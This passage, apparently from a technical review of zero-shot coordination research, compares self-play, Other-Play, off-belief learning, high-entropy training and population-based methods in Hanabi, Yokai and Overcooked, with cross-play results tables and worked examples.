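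The full game also lets Alice show Bob the animal, which reduces the reward by 3. A stranger can understand this without any earlier agreement, and the pair gets 7. As with the 0.9 lever, self-play agents pass over this option because a private code earns 10. Either player may also back out for a sure payoff of 1. Bob earns more by backing out until the signal makes one animal more than 55% likely, so this option can delay the formation of a code, but it doesn't remove the reward for having one.

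### Relabelled conventions and different conventions

The two codes in the guessing game are relabellings of each other, because swapping the words "cat" and "dog" turns one into the other. Relabelled conventions are equally good, and a game can have many of them. The five colors in Hanabi can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a code that gives each color a different meaning has 120 versions. If two runs each learn one of these at random, they learn the same version one time in 120 and agree on average about one color in five.

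Other conventions differ in substance, so renaming cannot turn one into another. Hu and colleagues found examples among agents they had trained to treat all colors alike. One agent tended to use color hints to tell its partner to save a card, while another used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", so the two would misunderstand each other.

You could tell the two cases apart by renaming the colors for one agent in every possible way. If one of the renamings restores the full self-play score, the agents had the same convention under different labels. Relabelled conventions have equal payoffs, so payoffs don't help predict which one a run will reach. But when conventions differ in substance, one of them may earn more or be easier to learn, and separate runs may then reach it more often.

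### Current results in Hanabi and Yokai

Many current experiments use independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent acts only on its own observations. During training, agents get a bonus for unpredictable choices, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of that bonus. Cross-play scores depend heavily on this coefficient, so a score for "plain self-play" means little unless the coefficient is reported with it.

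Forkel and colleagues trained two-player Hanabi agents with a coefficient of 0.01 and four seeds. The agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues retested the same four networks and got 24.53 and 15.63. The increase in cross-play scores from 2.52 in 2020 doesn't measure progress, because the earlier experiment used another training method and varied the architecture.

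With more players, cross-play almost disappears. Forkel and colleagues filled every seat with an agent from a different run and got these scores:

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

A two-player game has one pair of players who must understand each other's hints, and a five-player game has ten. Any misread hint can lose the team one of its three shared lives.

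*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark based on another cooperative card game. In its smaller version, nine cards of three colors lie face down, and the players must group them by color. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Hints can be ambiguous or false. A player may also end the game early, which earns far more if the cards are correctly grouped but forfeits the win if they aren't. To end the game at the right moment, a player has to infer the cards it hasn't seen from its partner's moves.

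Over twelve seeds, with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, pairs of IPPO agents averaged 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. The researchers kept showing the agents the colors of cards they had already seen, so forgetting can't explain the difference. A pair that used every hint correctly and never ended early would score 4, so strangers would have scored higher with that safer strategy.

In self-play, agents ended 89% of games early and won 92% of those. With strangers, they ended 35% of games early and won half of those. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the cards' colors from the networks' internal states. The classifiers were less accurate when the agents played with strangers, which suggests that the agents had become more hesitant and had also lost track of the cards.

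With three players, the scores were 7.8 in self-play and 0.2 in cross-play. In the full game with sixteen cards, two agents showed no gap because they hadn't learned to play and scored 0.0 in both.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Agents can fail with strangers even when their conventions don't clash. In the original Overcooked benchmark, two cooks fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it in a small shared kitchen. Both can see the whole kitchen. Researchers used the game for years to test whether agents could coordinate with unfamiliar partners, including people. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly tests something other than that ability.

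A variant of the guessing game illustrates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and Bob can always work out the animal from whether the number is odd or even. This works whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need to agree on one. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed when paired with one another. Each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit, and had not learned how to respond when a stranger lit a different one. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

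To see whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary self-play. They trained ten more using only self-play that started from varied points in games between agents from different runs. The agents in this second group never trained with one another, but they had practiced in the kinds of situations that arise when strangers play together.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
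|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In two others, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the varied starts removed most of the gap. A method can therefore do well in the original game by preparing agents for more situations, and researchers may mistake that preparation for skill at coordinating.

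Gessler and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that varied starts nearly close the gap in every kitchen. In Coordination Ring the gap fell only from 118 to 71, so clashing conventions may still matter there. The ten runs also drew their starting points from a shared pool, which made them less independent than ordinary runs.

Overcooked V2 gives agents something they have to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, the game picks the recipe at random, and in the new layouts only one cook can see it. Wrong deliveries can cost points. The layouts differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe:

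- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the cooks learn after each delivery whether it was right.
- In Demo Cook, the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

In all of them, the cooks can also invent signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on a counter. Gessler and colleagues trained agents with PPO self-play on ten seeds and got the scores below. Chirra and colleagues use the same scores as their baseline.

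| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 60 |

Four of the six cross-play scores are below zero, so those pairs did worse than if they had delivered nothing. Recordings of the games show that they scored poorly because self-play agents signaled the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with an unfamiliar partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

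All four of those scores stayed negative with varied starts, which supports the view that the new layouts test conventions. On Demo Cook Simple, however, the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, so much of the gap there also came from unfamiliar situations.

### Clusters, weak runs and shared seeds

An average cross-play score can be far from the score of any pair. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, where ordinary self-play agents averaged 59 with strangers, Gessler and colleagues found that some pairs scored as well as agents did in self-play, many scored low and some failed completely. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the average was −55 with a standard deviation of 124. You would get roughly these figures if a quarter of the pairs scored 154 and the rest about −125. The share of pairs that work well together is more useful than the average for predicting what happens when two particular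 agents meet.

Researchers can also easily overestimate the precision of a cross-play average, because the cells aren't independent. Ten runs fill 90 cells, and each run appears in 18 of them. Suppose one run in ten is faulty and scores 0 with everyone, while sound runs score 20 with one another. A set of ten runs with one faulty run averages 16, and the usual formula, which treats the cells as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.85. But another set of ten might contain no faulty runs and average 20, or contain two and average 12.4. Because of this variation between sets, the true standard error is about 3.4, four times as large.

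Forkel and colleagues' remedy is to use each run in only one pairing. This takes a lot of computing time, because ten independent pairs require twenty runs, and a single run of two-player Hanabi took them more than 40 hours on one graphics processor. Partly for this reason, they used the conventional formula for their main Hanabi results.

The four-player cross-play score is reported as 0.31 with a standard error of 0.02, which is misleading because there were only four runs to fill the four seats. The average therefore covers 24 seating orders of the same four agents, and another set of four might do much better. The five-player result has the same problem. Scores collapsed in the three-, four- and five-player games, so a general failure is likely, but the standard errors don't measure how much the score would vary between groups of agents.

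In Wolski and colleagues' Yokai experiments, three of the eight runs of one set-up were noticeably worse than the rest. Those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so their low scores can look like competent agents failing to coordinate. Wolski and colleagues also use each run in only one pairing, which gives a correct estimate of the uncertainty. This doesn't change the expected share of pairs with a weak run, although they argue that the usual method gives weak runs too much weight. Checking each run's self-play score, or reporting the average without the worst run as Hu and colleagues did, deals more directly with weak runs.

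### Partners made by other methods

Self-play agents that play well with agents trained from other seeds can still play poorly with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club to play Hanabi with the published self-play agent that had scored 20.99 when paired with agents from other seeds. The human-agent pairs averaged 9.15 and lost all three lives in 85% of the games.

Chirra and colleagues tested the IPPO agents with Hanabi bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players use. The plain IPPO agents averaged 15.63 with agents trained from other seeds, 13.60 with the bots trained on human games and 3.96 with the Will-Hanabi bot. A higher entropy coefficient raised the score with other seeds to 24.43, close to the maximum of 25, but the score with the bots trained on human games fell to 11.64 and the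 score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose only to 4.41.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports similar failures among methods designed for play with strangers. Most of them, though not the paper's own method, scored much lower when their agents were paired with agents trained by another method than with agents trained by the same method with other seeds. Unfamiliar situations may explain part of the drop, because one of the two test games was the original Overcooked.

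Smaller differences between developers may do less harm. Wolski and colleagues found that varying details of the code as well as the seed made no meaningful difference for one modified form of self-play in Yokai. But this applies only if the developers have agreed on a training method.

If different companies train their agents on the same human text, those agents may also share language and customs that they could use to guess what a signal means. Self-play agents that start from random weights have no such shared background, so experiments that change only the seed can't show how much it would help.

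## Experiments that change the learning rule

In zero-shot coordination, developers may share a general learning rule but not the strategies it produces. A good rule would lead all their agents to the same equilibrium. Plain self-play doesn't do this because it rewards private codes. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that remove this reward or that make training reach the same result from any starting point.

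### Training with relabelled partners

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ is the policy for the first seat and π₂ the policy for the second. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the pair with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))].

Here φ is a randomly drawn symmetry of the game, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling, and E_φ is the average over all the symmetries. In practice, each agent sees every training game under its own random labels. An agent can't learn to rely on its partner breaking ties the same way, because the partner's labels keep changing.

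The three-action game from the first section has two symmetries, leaving the labels alone and swapping "first" and "second". If both agents always play the first action, they score 2 without the swap and −2 with it, for an average of 0. If both always play the third action, they score 1 either way. Now suppose each agent plays one of the first two actions with probability q. With random labels, they average 0 when both do so and 1 otherwise, so the expected score is 1 − q². Lowering q always raises this score. Training therefore leads to the third action, whereas self-play does not.

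Hu and colleagues argued that no rule can do better than Other-Play. Without shared labels, a developer's learning rule cannot favour one relabelling of a policy over another, so all of them are equally likely. The developer's best option is therefore the policy that scores highest when the partner has a random relabelling of it, which is the policy Other-Play chooses. If everyone else uses Other-Play, no developer gains by switching to another rule.

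Other-Play's results in Hanabi depend heavily on the training method it is combined with. In one set of five runs, Other-Play agents averaged 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. Muglich and colleagues added Other-Play, with all 120 color symmetries, to a different method and raised the cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61.

Random relabelling can't prepare agents for conventions that no symmetry of the game maps onto their own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, observed that Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently came to use rank hints to say "play this card". They then trained an agent to use color hints for this purpose by giving it extra reward for color hints early in training. The ordinary Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 when paired with it. No symmetry of Hanabi turns a rank into a color, so relabelling had not prepared them for such a partner.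 The experiment also shows path dependence, since a temporary early reward determined which convention the agent ended up with.

### When several policies are equally good

The argument for Other-Play assumes that only one policy, apart from relabellings, has the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail in a two-round game with two interchangeable players and two interchangeable levers. In each round, both players pull a lever at the same time and get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

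In the first round the players can only pull levers at random, so they match half the time. After a mismatch they have to guess again, but after a match they can succeed in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan averages 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5 in the second round. Treutlein and colleagues found that separate training runs learned the two plans about equally often. With an even split, agents paired from different runs would average 0, the same as if they had pulled levers at random throughout.

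Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a shared tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several policies, scores each with this function, and releases the highest-scoring one. To turn the record of a game into a score, they used a neural network whose random weights were set by an agreed seed. They first replaced each label in the record with a number showing only the order in which it first appeared, so relabelling a policy doesn't change its score.

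The numbers are arbitrary, but they rank the two plans the same way for everyone. If each plan is equally likely in every run, a developer who trains four policies has a 1 in 16 chance of never getting the preferred plan. In an experiment with 320 training runs, choosing among up to 32 policies brought the cross-play score close to the best possible.

As the first section noted, zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude such arbitrary agreements. A natural preference might sometimes replace them. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared bias towards simplicity could justify repeating a successful choice. But in another of their games, one player has an extra task, which distinguishes the players. Every optimal policy under Other-Play then has one particular player switch levers after a failed first round. They consider this arbitrary and would prefer both players to randomize. But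 randomizing scores lower under the Other-Play objective, so Other-Play never learns to do it and a tie-breaking function cannot select it.

Adding a third lever to the original two-lever game removes the tie. After a match, switching could mean either of two levers, so the players repeat. After a mismatch, only one lever remains that neither player pulled, and both can choose it. Muglich and colleagues report that players can therefore always match in the second round. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, players average 1/3 in the first round and 1 in the second, for a total of 4/3.

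### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries, which developers may not know. Muglich and colleagues instead train a separate network to find "expected return symmetries", which are changes of actions and observations that turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well. These include the game's ordinary symmetries and can include others. For example, two conventions may lead through different intermediate states to the same total reward. Swapping them is an expected return symmetry but not an ordinary one, because it changes the course of the game.

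Each developer trains a set of self-play agents, learns symmetries from them, and then runs Other-Play with those symmetries. In Hanabi, 11 learned symmetries raised the cross-play score to 21.64, compared with 8.61 for all 120 known symmetries. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. Much of the gap between the two therefore closed because the agents did worse with their own partners. The method still fails in the two-lever game, where no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

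### Off-belief learning in the Cat and Dog game

Off-belief learning is a learning rule that stops agents from reading private meanings into each other's actions, without relabelling the partner. "Off-Belief Learning" illustrates it with the Cat and Dog game, the original version of the guessing game in the previous section. As before, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. In this version, Alice signals with a light bulb, she loses 5 instead of 3 for removing a barrier to reveal the animal, and Bob gets 0.5 instead of 1 for leaving.

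| Alice | Bob | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | – | 1 |
| Reveals the animal | Names it | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Signals | Guesses right | 10 |
| Signals | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Signals | Leaves | 0.5 |

Self-play agents again learn private codes that average 0 with strangers, whereas revealing the animal would earn 5 with any partner who can see.

An off-belief agent chooses its best action by assuming that all past actions came from a fixed starting policy, usually one that acts at random, and that all future actions will come from the policy it is now learning.

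Suppose the light is on. Bob assumes that Alice chose her action at random, so he learns nothing from the light and still thinks a cat is 50% likely. Guessing earns 0 on average, so he leaves and earns 0.5. If Alice has removed the barrier, Bob can see the animal and doesn't need to interpret her choice. He names the animal and earns 10.

Alice assumes that Bob will act this way. Signalling is therefore worth 0.5 to her, leaving is worth 1, and revealing is worth 5, so she reveals the animal. In ten independent runs, Hu and colleagues found that off-belief agents scored 5 in both self-play and cross-play.

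The second assumption is essential. If Alice learned the best reply to a random Bob, she would expect him to guess badly even after he saw the animal. With his three options equally likely, revealing would earn about −4.8, so she would leave. Agents trained that way did leave in the same experiment. When the process was repeated, and each new agent learned to play with the previous one, the agents went from leaving to an arbitrary code without ever trying revealing.

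Off-belief learning has only one solution because the starting policy fixes every belief before learning begins. Bob's beliefs don't depend on what Alice learns, so the two agents' habits can't reinforce each other. Bob's last move has a definite value in each situation, which determines the values of the move before it, and so on back to the first move. Hu and colleagues proved that the same starting policy always gives the same result, provided the agents take turns and choose better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula.

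Off-belief learning can fail to produce a unique policy when agents act simultaneously. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Developers can pretend that one agent moves first and hide its move from the other, but the result may depend on which agent they put first, so they would have to agree on that too.

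In Hanabi, an agent trained this way uses only the literal meaning of hints. These agents averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They fully knew the color and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. The researchers then repeated the process with the first policy in place of the random one. A level 2 agent assumes its partner acted like a sensible level 1 agent, so it can infer something from what the partner did or avoided. By level 4, the average cross-play score had risen to 23.76.

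The theorem doesn't cover all the errors that arise in practice. Hu and colleagues noticed that runs of the Cat and Dog game began to diverge at higher levels, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them accurately. In Hanabi, the agent also needs a network that estimates its hidden cards. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this network has to make estimates in situations unlike those it trained on, and proposes ways to make it more accurate.

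### Why off-belief agents ignore precedent

People who have just coordinated often repeat what they did. An off-belief agent can't learn to do this, because it treats its partner's past choices as random. Suppose both players pull the same lever in the first round of the three-lever game. An off-belief agent treats the match as a coincidence that carries no information about its partner's next choice, so it pulls a random lever again and matches one time in three. Over the two rounds, the pair averages 2/3 instead of the 4/3 that Other-Play agents can get. More levels don't help here, because the level 1 policy is itself random.

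The assumption that removes private codes therefore also removes conventions that partners could have formed while playing together. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for new methods that let agents adapt to one another during a game. Other-Play allows such conventions in principle but has had little success with them in larger games. Chirra and colleagues reproduce results for the two Overcooked V2 layouts where cooks must agree on signals as they play. Other-Play's cross-play scores there are −3 and −11, which are better than plain self-play's −81 and −30 but still negative.

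### A theorem about entropy

A much simpler change is to raise the entropy coefficient, which increases the bonus for unpredictable choices. Forkel and colleagues proved that if the bonus is large enough, training can converge to only one point.

Their theorem concerns agents that store a separate number for each action in each situation, where a higher number makes the action more likely. It assumes exact gradient flow, meaning gradient training with infinitely small steps and no sampling error. Under these conditions, every cooperative game with finitely many states, actions and rounds has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient. Above that threshold, training approaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the symmetries of the game.

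In outline, the bonus alone would pull every policy towards choosing at random. Since rewards are bounded, a large bonus eventually brings any policy close to random, wherever it began. In that region, the pull of the bonus is stronger than the feedback between the two agents' habits, so there is exactly one resting point and training moves steadily towards it. Relabelling a resting point with a symmetry of the game also gives a resting point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, so it can't favor "first" over "second".

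You can find the threshold for the three-action game by hand. At a resting point, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is its expected score and α is the entropy coefficient. We start with both agents playing the first and second actions with probability p each, then tilt both agents slightly towards the first action, so that the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is a small number d. The first action now earns about 4pd more than the second, which sustains a tilt of 4pd/α. If α is above 4p, this is smaller than d and the tilt dies out. Solving the resting-point condition together with α = 4p gives p ≈ 0.27 and a threshold of about 1.10. Forkel and colleagues trained five seeds at each of six coefficients and located the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

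### Removing the randomness after training

A policy with that much randomness doesn't play well. At the threshold in the three-action game, each agent plays the third action only about 45% of the time, and the pair averages 0.70. Forkel and colleagues therefore apply greedification after training, which makes the agent always take the action it gave the highest probability in each situation. In this game that is the third action, so the score rises to 1. Greedification preserves the symmetry, and it works if training has ranked the actions correctly, even when their probabilities are close.

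The ranking can be wrong, however, because the agents learned it with unreliable partners. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the Cat and Dog game, revealing the animal subtracts 3 from the payoff, and leaving gives 1, whichever player leaves. With a coefficient of 8.3, the formula above implies that once Bob has seen the animal, he names it correctly 70% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and otherwise leaves, for an average payoff of about 6.6. After subtracting the 3, Alice expects 3.6 from revealing, so she prefers it to leaving. Greedification then removes Bob's errors, and the pair gets 7.

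If revealing carries a penalty of 8 instead, Alice expects −1.4 from it and prefers to leave for 1. Revealing would have earned 2 if Bob were reliable. Forkel and colleagues found no coefficient that solved this version. Low coefficients produced private codes, and Alice no longer revealed at coefficients high enough to prevent them.

In another counterexample, agents choose among three actions and get a reward only if they match: 3 for either of the first two actions and 2 for the third. Agents that haven't trained together do best by choosing the third. But with a near-random partner, each of the first two actions yields about 1 on average and the third about 0.67, so agents trained with a high entropy coefficient rank the first two equally and above the third. If they then choose between those two at random, they average 1.5 instead of 2. High entropy keeps the agents from breaking the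 symmetry between the first two actions, but they don't learn to avoid those actions.

The effect of the bonus also depends on how developers calculate it. In the theorem, the bonus rewards an agent for being unpredictable in the situations it meets, but not for steering towards situations where it can be unpredictable later. Some methods reward both. Suppose an agent is trained with one of these methods, and a score of 2 in the three-action game leads to an extra round with ten meaningless choices. A larger bonus then makes that round more attractive, which strengthens the incentive to settle on one of the first two actions.

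An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary training, with finite steps and noisy estimates. The researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although they still believe it is true. The remaining proof shows that the outcome does not depend on the starting state above the threshold, but it does not show that chance events during training are harmless.

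### Results in Hanabi and Yokai

Changing this coefficient had a large effect on Hanabi scores. The table gives Forkel and colleagues' scores for greedified agents. The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
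| 4 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the ordinary training method did better than the specialized methods, including off-belief learning, which scored 24.30. Policies trained with somewhat different coefficients also played well together, as long as both coefficients were high.

The low-coefficient scores are uncertain. Forkel and colleagues report another set of four two-player runs at 0.01, apparently with the same settings, that averaged 22.78 instead of 15.45. At 0.05, the two sets averaged 24.45 and 24.48. A higher coefficient therefore seems to improve the score and make it more predictable.

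"Use a high entropy coefficient" isn't a complete instruction, though. Another setting, λ, controls how much agents learn from the actual results of games and how much from a network's estimates of future scores. With the coefficient at 0.05, two-player Hanabi agents scored as follows:

| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
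| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

A developer who looked only at self-play would choose 0.8 and lose eight points with independently trained partners. Forkel and colleagues explain that errors in the estimates can favor one of several symmetric actions and push the agents towards it. Compatibility also depends on the network's design, since networks without memory needed much higher coefficients.

Yokai has been harder. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with coefficients so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. Chirra and colleagues list the published scores for the nine-card version described earlier:

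| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

High entropy more than doubled the cross-play score, but only to about 4 points, the score available to a pair that never ends the game early. Other-Play scored slightly higher. The methods rank differently here than in Hanabi, so it is hard to recommend one rule for games that developers haven't seen yet.

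### Partners from outside the method

All these cross-play scores come from agents that used the same learning rule. Chirra and colleagues also included off-belief agents in the Hanabi tests described earlier, which paired agents with bots trained on human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot.

| Agents | Same method, other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
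| Off-belief, level 4 (2021 version) | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief, level 6 (later version) | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The high-entropy agents have the best scores in the first column, but when paired with the bots trained on human games, they score eight points less than the 2021 off-belief agents. The entropy theorem helps explain both results. Under the theorem, training can lead every user of the rule to the same policy, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone else would arrive at that policy or understand it.

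Off-belief agents may do better because they start from the literal meaning of hints, which every player shares, and add inferences one level at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, since the later off-belief agents averaged only 14.92 with the same bots. The two versions differ in both the number of levels and the underlying training method, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. Neither version did well with the Will-Hanabi bot.

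Agents from two developers can also coordinate poorly because the developers picked different learning rules for the same purpose. In the 2021 experiments, level 4 off-belief agents averaged 14.46 with an ordinary Other-Play agent, although both kinds scored above 21 with agents of their own kind trained from other seeds. But the off-belief agents averaged 21.78 with the Other-Play agent that used color hints, so compatibility between rules depended on the convention that a particular training run had reached.

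### Independent implementations of one rule

Even developers who agree on a rule will write different code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and depth, weight initialization, learning rate schedule and the value of λ. They trained each one with eight seeds, which gave 176 policies. They discarded the 11 implementations whose self-play scores averaged less than 5.

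Among the remaining eleven, agents averaged 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with other seeds of their own implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with agents from other implementations, so the test showed no sign that differences in code did further harm.

This is good evidence that results for Other-Play don't depend on everyone running identical code, but the experiment covered only one game, one underlying training method and one rule. One team made all the variants, and independent teams might interpret the rule itself differently. The experiment also provides no evidence about high entropy in Hanabi, where changing λ alone lowered scores by many points. Half the implementations failed the self-play test, so developers would have to check that their own agents are competent before expecting this result.

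The implementations also shared an exact description of the game. Developers of real systems would each build their own simulator, with its own errors. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier versions of the zero-shot coordination problem assume that everyone knows the same rules and payoffs, and knows that the others know them.

The lever game shows why small errors could matter. Suppose each developer's simulator gets the payoffs of the nine best levers slightly wrong, so that one appears to pay 1.01 and another 0.99. The levers are then no longer symmetric, so Other-Play has nothing to relabel and becomes ordinary self-play. Each developer's agent learns to pull whichever lever its own simulator overvalues most. Anwar and colleagues address this by training agents on many versions of a game while showing them only inaccurate descriptions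 of each. They report that such agents can coordinate well with new partners even when they don't share an exact description of the game.

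## Experiments that change the training partners or the environment

An agent learns habits that work with its training partners, so a developer can change which habits it learns by changing those partners, without changing the learning algorithm. In self-play, the agent's only partner is a copy of itself, which has the same habits. Researchers have replaced this copy with models of human players and with large groups of other agents. They have also kept self-play and varied the task.

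### Agents trained with a model of human players

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the Overcooked benchmark to test whether self-play agents could work with people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate the players in half of the recordings and used it as a training partner. A second network, trained the same way on the other half, stood in for a human in the tests.

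Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but struggled to match the imitation network when paired with the human stand-in. Agents trained with the first imitation network did much better. In a study with 60 people, these agents outscored self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched them in the other two.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the imitation network that stood in for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the network couldn't do. In the kitchen called Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the human model sometimes kept to their own route and sometimes followed the person's.

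The researchers also trained agents in a group that learned together, and these agents did badly with the stand-in too. Agents that learn together tend to adopt the same convention, so a larger group doesn't necessarily provide more varied partners.

A model of human behavior is limited by the data it is trained on. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how people and networks trained to imitate them divided the cooking and delivering between partners, and found that the networks covered only part of the range of human play.

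It is also unclear how much of the 2019 agents' improvement came from learning human conventions. Some of it may have come from seeing more situations in training, because an imitation network acts more randomly than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results, but it became more plausible when Gessler and colleagues later removed much of the cross-play gap in the same game by varying the starting points.

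### Training with a frozen population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a population of artificial partners instead of a human model. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their seed.
2. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, the network when it reaches half its final reward, and the finished network. This gives 96 partners.
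3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The partners are frozen, so only the new agent can adapt. If they kept learning, they could adopt its habits. The new agent's network has a memory, so it can choose its actions based on what a partner has done so far in a game.

Partners trained from different seeds have different conventions, and early versions of those partners are less skilled. Strouse and colleagues measured the effect of including the early versions by training some agents only with finished partners. Scores are deliveries per game, averaged over five kitchens.

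| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both groups trained with the same 32 seeds, so the large difference comes from exposure to weaker partners. An agent trained only with experts doesn't learn what to do when its partner stands still or blocks the way. This matters when the partner is a person, because people moved much less than the artificial cooks did. Also varying the partners' network design brought no further improvement.

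In a study with 114 people, fictitious co-play agents achieved the highest team scores, and participants preferred them to the alternatives, including agents trained with a human model. The comparison with the human-model agents is weaker than it looks because the human model learned from only half of the five games available for each kitchen.

### Partners missing from the population

Fictitious co-play did much worse in Overcooked V2, where one cook has to tell the other the recipe. Gessler and colleagues trained ten fictitious co-play agents for each of six layouts. Their average cross-play scores ranged from 1 to 46. These scores were higher than those of plain self-play in four layouts and lower in two. Chirra and colleagues still used them as a baseline in November 2026.

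Gessler and colleagues suggest that their population may have been too small. They also point out that these agents had trained only with self-play partners, so another fictitious co-play agent was an unfamiliar kind of partner. Strouse and colleagues had not paired their agents with one another in the tests described above.

The kind of partner in the population may matter as well as the number. In the two layouts where a cook can give up reward to display the recipe, self-play favors private signals that don't reduce reward, so a population of self-play agents may contain few partners that use the display, even if it includes many seeds.

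Covering every convention can take many training partners. Suppose a code has 120 equally likely versions, as with the relabelled color codes in Hanabi, and each training partner uses one at random. With 32 partners, the chance that at least one uses the same version as a stranger is 1 − (119/120)³², or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 358 partners.

An agent may still coordinate well with a new partner that resembles the one it trained with. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this in Hanabi with 30 self-play agents, ten from each of three training methods. For every pairing, they calculated how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations between 0.87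 and 0.91).

They then made agents more tolerant of unexpected actions by replacing 20% of the training partner's actions with random ones late in training. For the weakest of the three methods, the score rose from 7.70 to 11.38 with agents trained from other seeds, and from 9.97 to 12.14 with agents from the other two methods. Training with random errors can prepare an agent for a partner that sometimes acts unexpectedly, but the agent can't learn another partner's conventions from those errors.

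### Making the population more varied

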